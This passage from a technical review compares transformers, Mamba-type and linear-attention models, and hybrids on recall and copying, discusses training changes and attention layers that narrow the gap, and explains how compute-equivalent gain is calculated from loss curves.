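| Options listed, answer by letter | 5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Options listed, answer in full | 0 | 33.5% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| Options listed, answer in full | 5 | 46.6% | 29.2% | 30.7% |
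| Cloze | 0 | 37.3% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Cloze | 5 | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.2% |

In the cloze format, the three models distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. In the standard format, where the prompt lists the same options, both Mamba models dropped almost to chance. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the transformer's score in this format by 8 points but barely changed the Mamba models' scores. Waleffe and colleagues conclude that the models had the same knowledge, but the Mamba models couldn't route their knowledge of each option to a single answer letter. Attention can do this directly, because the position that produces the answer can attend to each option.

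Producing a letter can't be the only difficulty, since the Mamba models did almost as badly when they had to give the full answer. They seem to have had trouble using a list of options at all. The evidence that the models have equal knowledge is limited, because cloze scores of 38% to 39% are not far above chance and a modest difference could go undetected.

More training nearly closed the gap:

| After 3.5 trillion tokens, standard format | No examples | Five examples | Gain |
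|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45.69% | 50.07% | 4.38 |
| Mamba-2 | 47.25% | 48.70% | 1.45 |
| Hybrid | 51.46% | 53.60% | 2.14 |

(The text of the study attributes the gain of 1.45 points to the hybrid, but the printed scores show that it belongs to the pure Mamba-2.)

Mamba-2 had now learned the format, and it did better than the transformer without examples. The transformer still gained more from examples. It may be better at in-context learning, or Mamba-2 may have had less to gain because it had already learned the format. The longer run also used a batch four times as large and a learning rate three times as high, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the improvement.

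These models were matched only on benchmark averages, since Waleffe and colleagues published no losses for the pure Mamba models. After the longer run, even the averages no longer matched, with Mamba-2 at 70.6% and the transformer at 68.1% on the five other standard tests.

A four-option question is short, and more training nearly closed the gap without any increase in memory, so memory size did not cause the gap. The longer run helped Mamba-2 only a little on phone books, however.

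### Gather and aggregate heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced this routing to a few heads. They describe it as two steps:

1. A gather head condenses each option, including its letter, into the vector of the option's last token, usually the line break.
2. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt compares these condensed options and gives most of its weight to the right one. The information it brings back includes the letter.

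State-space layers also have heads, and each can be described by how strongly it weights earlier positions. Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in two Mamba-type models. In models cut down to the necessary parts, restricting the relevant heads to exactly these patterns did not change MMLU accuracy. However, the weights in the Mamba-type models were more spread out and leaked onto neighbouring tokens.

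The most striking results come from a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, that the researchers had cut down to its first 18 layers, with only one head in each of the last two:

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Average on six knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gather head and aggregate head | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate head only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather head only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

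Removing either head lowered MMLU accuracy to chance and left the knowledge scores unchanged. Bick and colleagues also infer that MMLU requires little knowledge, because the reduced model did well on it while scoring only 39% on the knowledge tests, where guessing would give about 33%. This inference is less convincing, because a model can't pick the right option two times out of three without knowing a good deal about the subjects. The knowledge tests measure the probability of whole answers, and the missing layers may have been needed to produce those probabilities.

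The full Llama model is much less fragile. On a list of 20 words paired with numbers, it retrieved the right number 85.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The researchers then ranked all heads by their importance for this task and disabled the top ones. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model they had trained to imitate Llama.

| Model | Heads disabled | MMLU | Knowledge tests | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
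|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0 | 68.1% | 68.5% | 3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 10 | 61.9% | 67.1% | 4.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 20 | 38.1% | 64.8% | 6.8 |
| Llamba, 8 billion | 0 | 60.7% | 69.1% | 4.1 |
| Llamba, 8 billion | 10 | 59.6% | 68.8% | 6.3 |
| Llamba, 8 billion | 20 | 59.0% | 68.6% | 7.0 |

Disabling these twenty heads, about 2% of Llama's 1,024, also reduced its score on grade-school mathematics from 27.3% to 9.4%. The wording of the test again made a large difference. Accuracy fell from 84% to 49% on science questions written as a conversation, but only from 55% to 47% on the same questions in their usual form.

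Bick and colleagues take Llamba's slow decline on MMLU as a sign that state-space models spread retrieval over many weaker heads. Their other results support this less clearly. Llamba's perplexity on LAMBADA rose quickly, and disabling ten heads in a smaller 3-billion-parameter Llamba cut its MMLU score from 52.5% to 42.6%, a larger drop than in the Llama model of the same size.

A model's knowledge score is a poor guide to how well it retrieves information. Llamba equalled Llama on the knowledge tests and trailed it by 7 points on MMLU. But even with all its heads, it scored 20% on SWDE, which asks for facts from a web page in the prompt, while Llama scored 91%.

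In hybrids, the attention layers perform the aggregate step. Disabling this step in nine attention heads of Zamba2-7B, which is mostly Mamba-2, reduced MMLU from 64.3% to 34.9% and left the knowledge scores at about 70%. The researchers picked these nine heads for their effect on MMLU. When they used the word-number task to choose heads instead, they had to disable about 50 to get a similar drop.

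To measure how much of the gap these heads explain, Bick and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama separately and assembled the layers into one model. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They restored the original Llama layers one at a time. Most layers made little difference or lowered the score, but the layer with the main aggregate heads raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring just one head in that layer raised it to 44%, and restoring two raised it to 50%. Two heads account for half of the 34-point gap in this model. The other half may come from the gather step or from errors that build up across separately trained layers.

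## Whether different training or a few attention layers close the gaps

There are three likely explanations for why fixed-state models fall behind at recall, copying and some kinds of in-context learning. Their memory may be too small, the ability may be hard for them to learn, or ordinary text may give them too little reason to learn it. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

- If the memory is too small, changing the training won't help, and only a larger memory will.
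- If the ability is hard to learn, the same kind of model may succeed with a different learning rate, a different shape or much more practice.
- If ordinary text gives too little reason to learn it, the model will improve when the training text repeats itself more often, or when tokens that need recall count for more in the loss.

All three explanations can be partly true. Transformers trained on the same text learn to copy, so a lack of incentive can't be the whole explanation, and it matters only if fixed-state models need a stronger incentive than transformers do.

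### Teaching a pretrained model to copy

Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained DeltaNet and softmax models two consecutive copies of a passage of web text. They counted how many tokens of the second copy each model predicted correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. They also ran the test with only one copy, because a model can guess many tokens from the preceding words of the passage alone. Without the first copy, DeltaNet predicted about half the tokens correctly.

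When the first copy was 2,048 tokens long, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the repetition and DeltaNet predicted 56%, only a little more than it could guess. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet gained almost nothing from the first copy. The softmax model fell to 33% because the repetition lay entirely beyond the 4,096-token contexts it had trained on.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on this task, using passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, and the softmax model copied perfectly up to that length. DeltaNet's memory was the same size as before, so memory size can't explain its earlier failure.

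DeltaNet did better than the softmax model on longer passages. The softmax model fell to 3% accuracy at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet still got 62% of tokens right at 16,384. After more training on passages of up to 16,384 tokens, DeltaNet reached 98% at that length and 77% at 32,768. The 77% amounts to about 25,000 correct tokens, well below the 73,000 items its 20 layers should be able to hold if their capacities add up.

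When DeltaNet gained this ability, its accuracy at predicting ordinary text without a first copy to work from fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. The experiment therefore shows that some setting of the weights lets this memory copy thousands of tokens, but not that a single setting can do this and also predict text well.

### Repeating sentences and reweighting the loss

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for a better balance by keeping ordinary language modelling as the task but rewarding recall more strongly. They used two methods, both during the last 20% of training, and kept the architecture and the number of tokens and training steps the same.

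Sentence repetition changes the text by copying stretches that average 64 tokens and begin and end at sentence boundaries, then inserting them at later sentence boundaries in the same context. The main experiments aimed for 10% of tokens to be copied text, and the repetition raised the share of AR-hits from 1.7% to 2.86%.

Thresholded LongCE (TLCE) leaves the text alone and changes how much each token counts. The model predicts every token twice, once with the full context (p_full) and once with a window of at most 512 tokens (p_short). The weight of the token is then

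w = min(p_full / p_short, 5) if p_full / p_short > e, otherwise w = 1

where e is about 2.72, so the full context has to lower the loss on the token by more than one nat. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 with the full context and 0.1 with the short one, it counts four times. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, it counts once. Tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of short context also keep a weight of 1, since the comparison would be unfair to the short window. The method has a blind spot: if the model can't yet use a distant cue, the full context doesn't raise the probability, and the token gets no extra weight.

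The table shows KDA's results on the six document tests. "Extraction" is the average for the two tests that ask for a labelled item, and "questions" is the average for the other four. The last column covers all six tests with the four-word prompts.

| Change in the last 20% of training | Overall loss | Extraction | Questions | Four-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.344 | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% |
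| Sentence repetition, 10% | +0.012 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% |
| Sentence repetition, 58% | +0.069 | 29.7% | 28.9% | 60.6% |
| LongCE (no threshold) | +0.087 | 29.3% | 34.6% | 52.3% |
| TLCE | +0.033 | 29.5% | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| TLCE and 10% repetition | +0.054 | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% |

Repetition trains exact matching, and it helped most when the prompt matched the text exactly. TLCE helped more on the questions. Raising the share of repetition to 58% increased loss far more and lowered extraction. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

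Averaged over all four linear-attention models, the two methods together raised extraction by 18.5 percentage points and question answering by 5.2, but they also raised the average perplexity on two ordinary texts, LAMBADA and WikiText, by 2.0 points. KDA became much better at recall, but its overall loss, which had been slightly lower than the transformer's, rose by three times that difference and ended slightly higher.

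Lack of practice was evidently part of the problem, because starting earlier helped a great deal. Using both methods throughout KDA's training raised extraction to 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of a normally trained transformer, and increased perplexity by about as much as before. In a smaller model with 62 million parameters, repetition throughout training improved accuracy on the four-word prompts by 21.4 points, compared with 8.0 points when it began in the last 10% of training. The overall loss rose by 0.029 nats in both cases.

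### What remains when the transformer gets the same training

These comparisons understate the gap between fixed-state models and transformers, because the transformer that the fixed-state models nearly match had ordinary training. When Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained softmax models with both methods, their extraction score rose from 52.1% to 65.4%. The linear-attention models' average rose from 15.7% to 34.2%, so the gap shrank only from 36 points to 31.

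The losses on distant AR-hits, where the earlier pair is 512 or more tokens back, show a similar pattern:

| Training | Softmax | KDA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.454 | 1.788 | 0.334 |
| Sentence repetition | 1.432 | 1.683 | 0.251 |
| TLCE | 1.103 | 1.358 | 0.255 |
| Both | 1.088 | 1.308 | 0.220 |

With both methods, KDA beat the normally trained transformer by 0.15 nats, and the other three models beat it by smaller amounts. But KDA still trailed a transformer that had the same training by about two thirds of its original deficit. A weak incentive therefore explains some of the gap between the architectures, perhaps a third in this test. It explains a larger part of why both kinds of model recall less than they could.

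On AR-hits with a closer earlier pair, KDA's deficit against an equally trained transformer hardly changed, going from 0.072 to 0.075 nats. This is limited evidence against the incentive explanation, because TLCE compares the full context with a window of up to 512 tokens, so a nearby cue usually appears in both and gets no extra weight. Most of the repeated sentences were probably also more than 512 tokens from the originals.

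Better recall of single tokens didn't always produce a complete answer. In tests that hide a number, code or pair of words in a long text, KDA trained with both methods throughout correctly predicted 98.1% of answer tokens when given the correct previous ones, up from 91.9%. When it had to write the whole answer from the standard prompt, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 54.4%. Some results were erratic. On one task the same model scored 99% at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000, a pattern with no obvious connection to how much it could store.

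### Learning rates, width and forgetting

Okpekpe and Orvieto provide more direct evidence that recall is hard for some fixed-state models to learn. Their finer search over learning rates had let Mamba succeed on MQAR, and they found the same sensitivity to learning rate in copying. A transformer learned to copy at a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba learned only within a narrow one.

The shape of the model mattered too:

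| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

A Mamba layer has about half the parameters of a transformer layer, which combines attention with a feed-forward network. Researchers therefore often double the number of layers to match parameter counts, as in the third row. Making the model wider instead gave perfect copying. If each channel has the same number of memory entries in both models, the deeper model had about 45% more memory in total than the wider one, but less in each layer. Jelassi and colleagues also used a 24-layer Mamba in their experiment, where it needed about 100 times as many examples as a transformer. Part of that difference may come from the Mamba model's depth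 and width.

Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay makes learning unstable. To learn that an early token matters later, a model needs a training signal that passes back through every step in between, and each decay factor shrinks that signal. In their tests on one-layer models, Mamba-2 was only slightly less sensitive than Mamba, while DeltaNet, which has no decay, was about as robust as a transformer.

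The copying layers trained by Lindqvist and Orvieto support the idea that gates are hard to learn. A KDA layer could in principle copy as well as a Gated DeltaNet layer with the same memory, because its update rule becomes Gated DeltaNet's if all the decay factors in a head are equal. But KDA failed to learn to do so, and got little more than half as many tokens right because it had learned to erase much of its memory. Turning off the decay after training cut its accuracy to 0.4%, because the rest of the layer had adapted to the forgetting.

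Decay can't be the only obstacle, though. DeltaNet had no decay, yet the pretrained DeltaNet language model could barely copy and had a larger deficit on AR-hits than KDA. Learning rates may also have contributed. Lindqvist and Orvieto used the same peak learning rate for all their language models, and Okpekpe and Orvieto tested only synthetic tasks, so nobody has measured how much tuning the learning rate separately for each model would narrow the gap in ordinary text.

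### Showing the text twice

Changing the prompt can also improve recall, without changing the weights. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) builds on the effect behind the reversed phone-book test, which is that a model needs to store less if the question comes before the document.

To check whether two lists have an item in common, a model that reads them in order must store all of the first list. If the first list has 1,000 items and the second has 5, it must store 1,000 items, but only 5 if the order is reversed. A form of linear attention that reads both lists twice provably needs memory only in proportion to the shorter list, whichever comes first. Gated convolutions such as Hyena don't get this benefit.

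The method gives the model the document and the question, then repeats both before the model answers. Across 16 models and six recall tests, including the extraction and question tests used by Lindqvist and Orvieto, accuracy rose by an average of 11.0 points. The paper describes all 16 models as recurrent, but its results include two transformers. The average gain for the 14 fixed-state models is 11.3 points.

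Three of the models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. Based is a linear-attention model with a large memory:

| Model | Text once | Text twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% | 10.0 |
| Based | 40.3% | 51.8% | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% | 11.8 |

Both fixed-state models had room for more of the relevant facts than they kept on one reading, so part of their problem was choosing what to store. But the transformer gained almost as much from the second reading, so the gap between it and Mamba narrowed by less than 2 points. Although the transformer stores every token, it too processes the document before the question, so its keys and values can't reflect the question until the second reading. Repetition also doubles the length of the prompt, though Based still processed a repeated prompt of 32,000 tokens about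 12 times as fast as an efficient version of attention processed it once.

Arora and colleagues then built JRT-RNN, a version of Based that processes the first 1,024 tokens in both directions. At 360 million parameters, it averaged 42.9% on the recall tests, compared with 29.2% for Based and 43.4% for a transformer, though it received some of the shorter documents twice. On 2,000-token documents, which extend beyond those first 1,024 tokens, it fell well behind the transformer. It was also worse than the ordinary fixed-state models at predicting rare word pairs that hadn't appeared in the context, perhaps because its training included fewer next-token predictions.

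### Adding attention only where the text repeats

Hybrids take a more direct approach and restore the transformer's lookup in a few layers. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues used hybrids to test whether recall was really what gated convolutions lacked. They built a minimal gated convolution, BaseConv, and added attention to three of its layers. In some versions, only certain tokens could use the attention:

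- a random selection of tokens;
- every token that had already occurred in the sequence, since these are the ones that might begin a repeated pair;
- tokens selected by a small learned component;
- all tokens.

These are the perplexities for the smaller models, which had 125 to 168 million parameters:

| Model | All tokens | AR-hits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
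| BaseConv | 12.90 | 8.68 | 13.29 |
| with attention for random tokens | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.83 |
| with attention for repeated tokens | 11.06 | 2.70 | 12.19 |
| with learned selection | 11.06 | 3.20 | 12.14 |
| with attention for all tokens | 9.57 | 2.01 | 10.76 |

Attention for repeated tokens closed 97.4% of the overall perplexity gap between BaseConv and the transformer. Part of that came from other tokens, where this hybrid beat the transformer. It still lagged slightly on AR-hits. At about 360 million parameters, the same method closed 85% of the gap in loss on AR-hits. Attention had to be available at the tokens that needed a lookup. Applying it to randomly selected tokens did not narrow the AR-hit gap at this size and raised overall perplexity from 11.01, for BaseConv alone, to 12.94.

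The larger hybrid, with attention for all tokens in those three layers, reached a lower perplexity than the transformer (8.59 versus 9.44) and used 18% less computation. So most of a transformer's attention layers are unnecessary for low perplexity, at least at this size.

This experiment shows which ability was missing but not why. An attention layer adds a memory that grows with the text and also makes exact lookup easy to learn, so its success could mean either that the model without it had too little memory or that it had difficulty learning lookup.

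### An 8-billion-parameter hybrid

Waleffe and colleagues tested a hybrid at a much larger scale, alongside their 8-billion-parameter transformer and Mamba-2 models. It had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, for a total of 56. Other papers usually count only the layers that mix information between tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) defines the hybridisation ratio as the number of such layers divided by the number with full attention, which gives (24 + 4)/4 = 7 for this hybrid and 4 for Olmo Hybrid.

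The researchers chose this proportion by training hybrids with 130 million parameters and different shares of attention layers. The loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention layers, and models with 840 million parameters gave the same result. The order of the layers made little difference. The final model began with a Mamba-2 layer, which conveys token order, so the attention layers needed no position encoding.

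These are the average scores after 3.5 trillion training tokens. RULER is a set of 13 artificial tests of finding, tracking and combining information in long texts. For the 32K versions, the researchers continued training on sequences of 32,000 tokens.

| Tests | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 standard tests | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Nine tests with long documents | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
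| The same, 32K versions | 45.6 | – | 44.2 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| RULER, 32K versions | 56.5 | – | 69.9 |

The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. Mamba-2 failed on phone books longer than about 1,000 tokens, but the hybrid was perfect up to 5,500 tokens, although it had trained on sequences of only 4,096. A version of the hybrid trained on sequences of 128,000 tokens gave the right number from phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

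Part of the hybrid's lead on RULER comes from a single variable-tracking task, on which the 32K transformer scored 0.35% and the hybrid 79.9%. The transformer scored so low because it tended to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt. Without this task, the hybrid's lead at 32K shrinks from 13 points to 8.

The hybrid did worse than the transformer on questions that combine facts from several documents. At 32K it scored 41.9 to the transformer's 48.2 on HotpotQA, and 29.1 to 35.5 on 2WikiMQA. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that irrelevant documents interfere with the Mamba-2 layers, which process the documents before the question. They also suspect that filling long training sequences with unrelated texts taught these layers to connect unrelated documents. But on the RULER version of HotpotQA, which adds different distracting passages, the hybrid led by 38.5 to 35.0. The hybrid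 was also more sensitive to wording. Small changes to the prompt moved its score on a third test, Musique, between 10.6 and 16.2, while the transformer's stayed between 15.3 and 17.7.

Four attention layers were enough to fix the failures on phone books. The pure Mamba-2 model had ample memory for 1,000 tokens, so the attention layers probably helped at that length by making the lookup easier to learn. In much longer texts, they also help because their memory grows with the text.

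The hybrid's cache is still 32 times smaller than the transformer's, because it holds keys and values for 4 layers with 8 key-value heads each, rather than 32 layers with 32 heads each. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate tokens up to eight times as fast in long contexts.

### Adoption, and MiniMax's return to full attention

Several large developers have since adopted hybrids. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) lists Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, all from 2025. The later Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are also hybrids. NVIDIA, where Waleffe and colleagues did their study, has built Nemotron models that combine Mamba-2 with attention.

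Theory suggests why these developers have kept some full attention. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy*, adding linear-attention layers brings only marginal gains, even if their number grows exponentially relative to the number of full-attention layers. Developers who convert a finished transformer into a hybrid must also choose which layers keep full attention. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this choice as central because replacing a critical layer can damage retrieval. Waleffe and colleagues could space their attention layers evenly because they trained their hybrid from scratch, so the lookup could develop in whichever layers had attention.

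The Chinese company MiniMax instead moved from linear attention in its M1 model to full attention throughout M2, released in October 2025. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes M2 as a 62-layer transformer with 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token. In a post explaining the decision, MiniMax (2025) said that it was still working on more efficient forms of attention, but that these could not yet definitively beat full attention in a real industrial system. It also cited the growing complexity of its systems and the range of uses they had to support.

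VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gives a more specific reason. In tests during M2's development, forms of attention that use less compute badly weakened multi-hop reasoning, the ability to connect separate clues in a long document. The hybrid built by Waleffe and colleagues had trouble on HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and Musique, which test the same ability. A few attention layers may therefore be enough to find a phone number but too few to combine several facts, although the mixed results on HotpotQA mean that training and prompt format could also be causes. For M3, MiniMax planned to use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

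## How compute-equivalent gain is calculated from loss

A developer choosing between full attention and a hybrid has to weigh a difference in loss, measured in nats, against differences in accuracy, measured in percentage points. Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) puts such improvements on one scale by expressing each as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

### The definition

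Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure to compare ways of improving a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the enhancement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C that also has the enhancement.
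3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

If the enhanced model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the CEG is 5. Every model in the comparison should have the best balance of size and training text for its compute. Otherwise, part of the gain could come from correcting a poor balance.

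Davidson and colleagues used published results, which often allowed only a lower bound on CEG. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's CEG on those tests is above 20. This figure applies only to those tests and that family of models. Similarly, a gain calculated from overall loss may not hold for a single skill such as recall.

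Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow the gain to vary with compute. For an old method and a new one, they define the CEG function f so that

the old method with compute C and the new method with compute C/f(C) perform equally well, for every C in the range considered.

A "method" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimizer and the balance between parameters and text. If an LSTM trained with 10^18 operations has the same loss as a transformer trained with 10^17, then f(10^18) = 10.

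The function is undefined where the old method can't match the new method's performance with any amount of compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) discusses the related case of a ratio so large that it means little, and recommends looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

### Reading the factor off two curves

The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has two inputs, parameters N and training tokens D. If a developer always picks the best combination of the two for a given compute, the law reduces to a curve with one input:

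L = E + a C^(−p), where p = αβ/(α + β)

With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues found for transformers, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent p is about 0.15. Suppose the new method follows a similar curve, L = E + b C^(−q). E is the same for both because it depends on the text, not the model. Setting the two losses equal gives

a C^(−p) = b (C/f)^(−q), so f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each method's loss above E is a straight line, and the gain is the horizontal distance between the lines, which are parallel when the exponents are equal.

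In this invented example, the old method has a = 1 and p = 0.10. One new method has b = 0.794 and the same exponent, and the other has b = 1 and an exponent of 0.15. Compute is in arbitrary units.

| Compute of old method | Loss above E | Same exponent: compute needed | Gain | Larger exponent: compute needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.1 | 10× | 1 | 1× |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 100 | 10× | 100 | 10× |
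| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 100,000 | 10× | 10,000 | 100× |

Both methods have a gain of 10× at a loss of 0.501 above E, so a comparison at only that loss wouldn't distinguish them.

When the exponents differ, the gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. If the new method, which has the larger exponent, uses 10,000 units, the old method needs 1,000,000 units to match its loss, a gain of 100×. If the old method uses 10,000 units, the new method needs 464, a gain of 22×. Davidson and colleagues fix the compute of the enhanced model, while the function f takes the compute of the old method as its input. The two conventions give the same gain only when the curves are parallel.

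Loss curves are also so flat that small differences in loss correspond to large factors. Using the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues calculate the compute needed to reach a loss L as

C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

On this curve, lowering the loss by 0.02 nats (about the variation between random seeds) takes about 10% more compute at a loss of 3.0 and about 30% more at a loss of 2.2.

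Hernandez and Brown met the same problem with image classifiers. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

### The transformer's gain, estimated from published models

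Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the transformer's CEG statistically in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected perplexities, mostly from published papers, for models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test sets: Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2. After excluding models with missing information, they analyzed 103 transformers and 127 other models, largely recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

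They fitted a version of the scaling law to all these results at once:

L = s × (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β)

N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that changes exponentially with the year of publication to represent general progress in methods. The factor s has a single fitted value below 1 for all transformers and is 1 for other architectures. The equation has no E because the data did not determine it well.

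According to the fit, using a transformer lowers the loss by 4.6% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 7.0%). To convert this into compute, Ho and colleagues calculated how far they could reduce a transformer's parameters and training data before its predicted loss rose to that of another architecture with the original amounts. The resulting CEG was 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×).

The factor is large because the fitted loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.024), for instance, lowering it by 4.6% takes 7.2 times the compute. With an exponent of −0.048, which Kaplan and colleagues found for transformers, it would take 2.7 times the compute. The interval for the CEG is therefore much wider than the interval for the loss, because it includes uncertainty about the slope of the curve as well as about the 4.6%.

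The estimate of 7.2× is for a training budget of 10^25 operations. At 10^22 it is 6.6×, nearly the same. But the equation gives all architectures the same exponents, which makes the fitted curves almost parallel, so this similarity is weak evidence about whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, and they warn against extrapolating gains without considering scale.

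#### Context length

Ho and colleagues did not control for the amount of context each model had in its test. They warn that tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context might show a larger gain for the transformer.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues made a rough estimate of the effect of context length by combining earlier measurements of how loss falls with longer contexts with data on how contexts had lengthened over the years. They estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from longer contexts. The estimate is for progress as a whole, and they did not work out how it would change the 7.2×.

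Other differences between the tests could have inflated the transformer's gain. Around the time of the first GPT models, researchers switched from whole-word tokens to parts of words. In one LSTM, this change alone lowered perplexity by about 30%. If the switch coincided with the move to transformers, the transformer's calculated gain could include some of the effect of the new tokens.

#### The figure of 61×

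Ho and colleagues also cite a much larger gain of 61×, which Hernandez and Brown measured on English-to-French translation. The 2017 transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation model built from LSTMs, with 61 times less training compute. It matched GNMT, Google's later LSTM-based system, with only 9 times less. Neither figure comes from language-modelling loss. Some writers attribute the larger estimate to Ho and colleagues themselves. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, credit them with estimating a 60× gain for the move from LSTMs to transformers.

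### Training LSTMs and transformers side by side

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain directly by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web-text dataset, C4, with the same tokenizer. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to about 20 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and fitted a curve to the lowest losses reached at each level of compute.

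They set E at 1.9 nats for every model, based on their own fits and earlier estimates. The other constants were:

| Model | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 design | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern design | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have similar exponents, so the design improvements made after 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. By the formula for f, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in that compute nearly doubles the gain.

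The modern transformer's gain was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 nats (a perplexity of 200) and 29× at 4.4 nats (a perplexity of 81). The rounded constants in the table give about 7× and 25×. Models with these losses are very weak. The 7.9× gain comes from the fitted curves, and comparing individual training runs instead gives 5.9×.

Multiplying the separate improvements together can also overstate the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the newer components of the transformer one at a time, the product of the measured effects was 3.55×. When they removed them all together, the measured effect was only 1.33×. With the move from the LSTM included, the product was 21.7×, compared with a measured total of 7.9×. A component removed alone may seem more valuable than it is because the rest of the model suits it and works less well without it.

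#### What a context of 128 tokens leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues trained the models on sequences of 128 tokens. The LSTMs tested by Kaplan and colleagues fell behind transformers from about the 100th token. If these LSTMs behaved the same way, they were at their weakest on only about a fifth of the tokens, compared with 90% in a 1,024-token context. A longer context would probably have produced a larger gain for the transformer, though Gundlach and colleagues did not test one.

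One training setting could have had the opposite effect. The LSTM's training signal passed back through only 32 tokens at a time, following a recipe from 2017, while the transformer's reached all 128. The LSTM could carry information further than 32 tokens, but it wasn't directly trained to do so. A longer training signal might have reduced the measured gap.

### Extrapolating to larger models

To compare their results with the history of the field, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of each year's largest models. They used the 2017 transformer design, with parameters and training text balanced as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. The transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM was about 77× at the 2017 level of compute and 352× at the 2023 level.

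The gain grows from 77× to 352× without any new invention, because the second figure is for the same two methods at thousands of times more compute.

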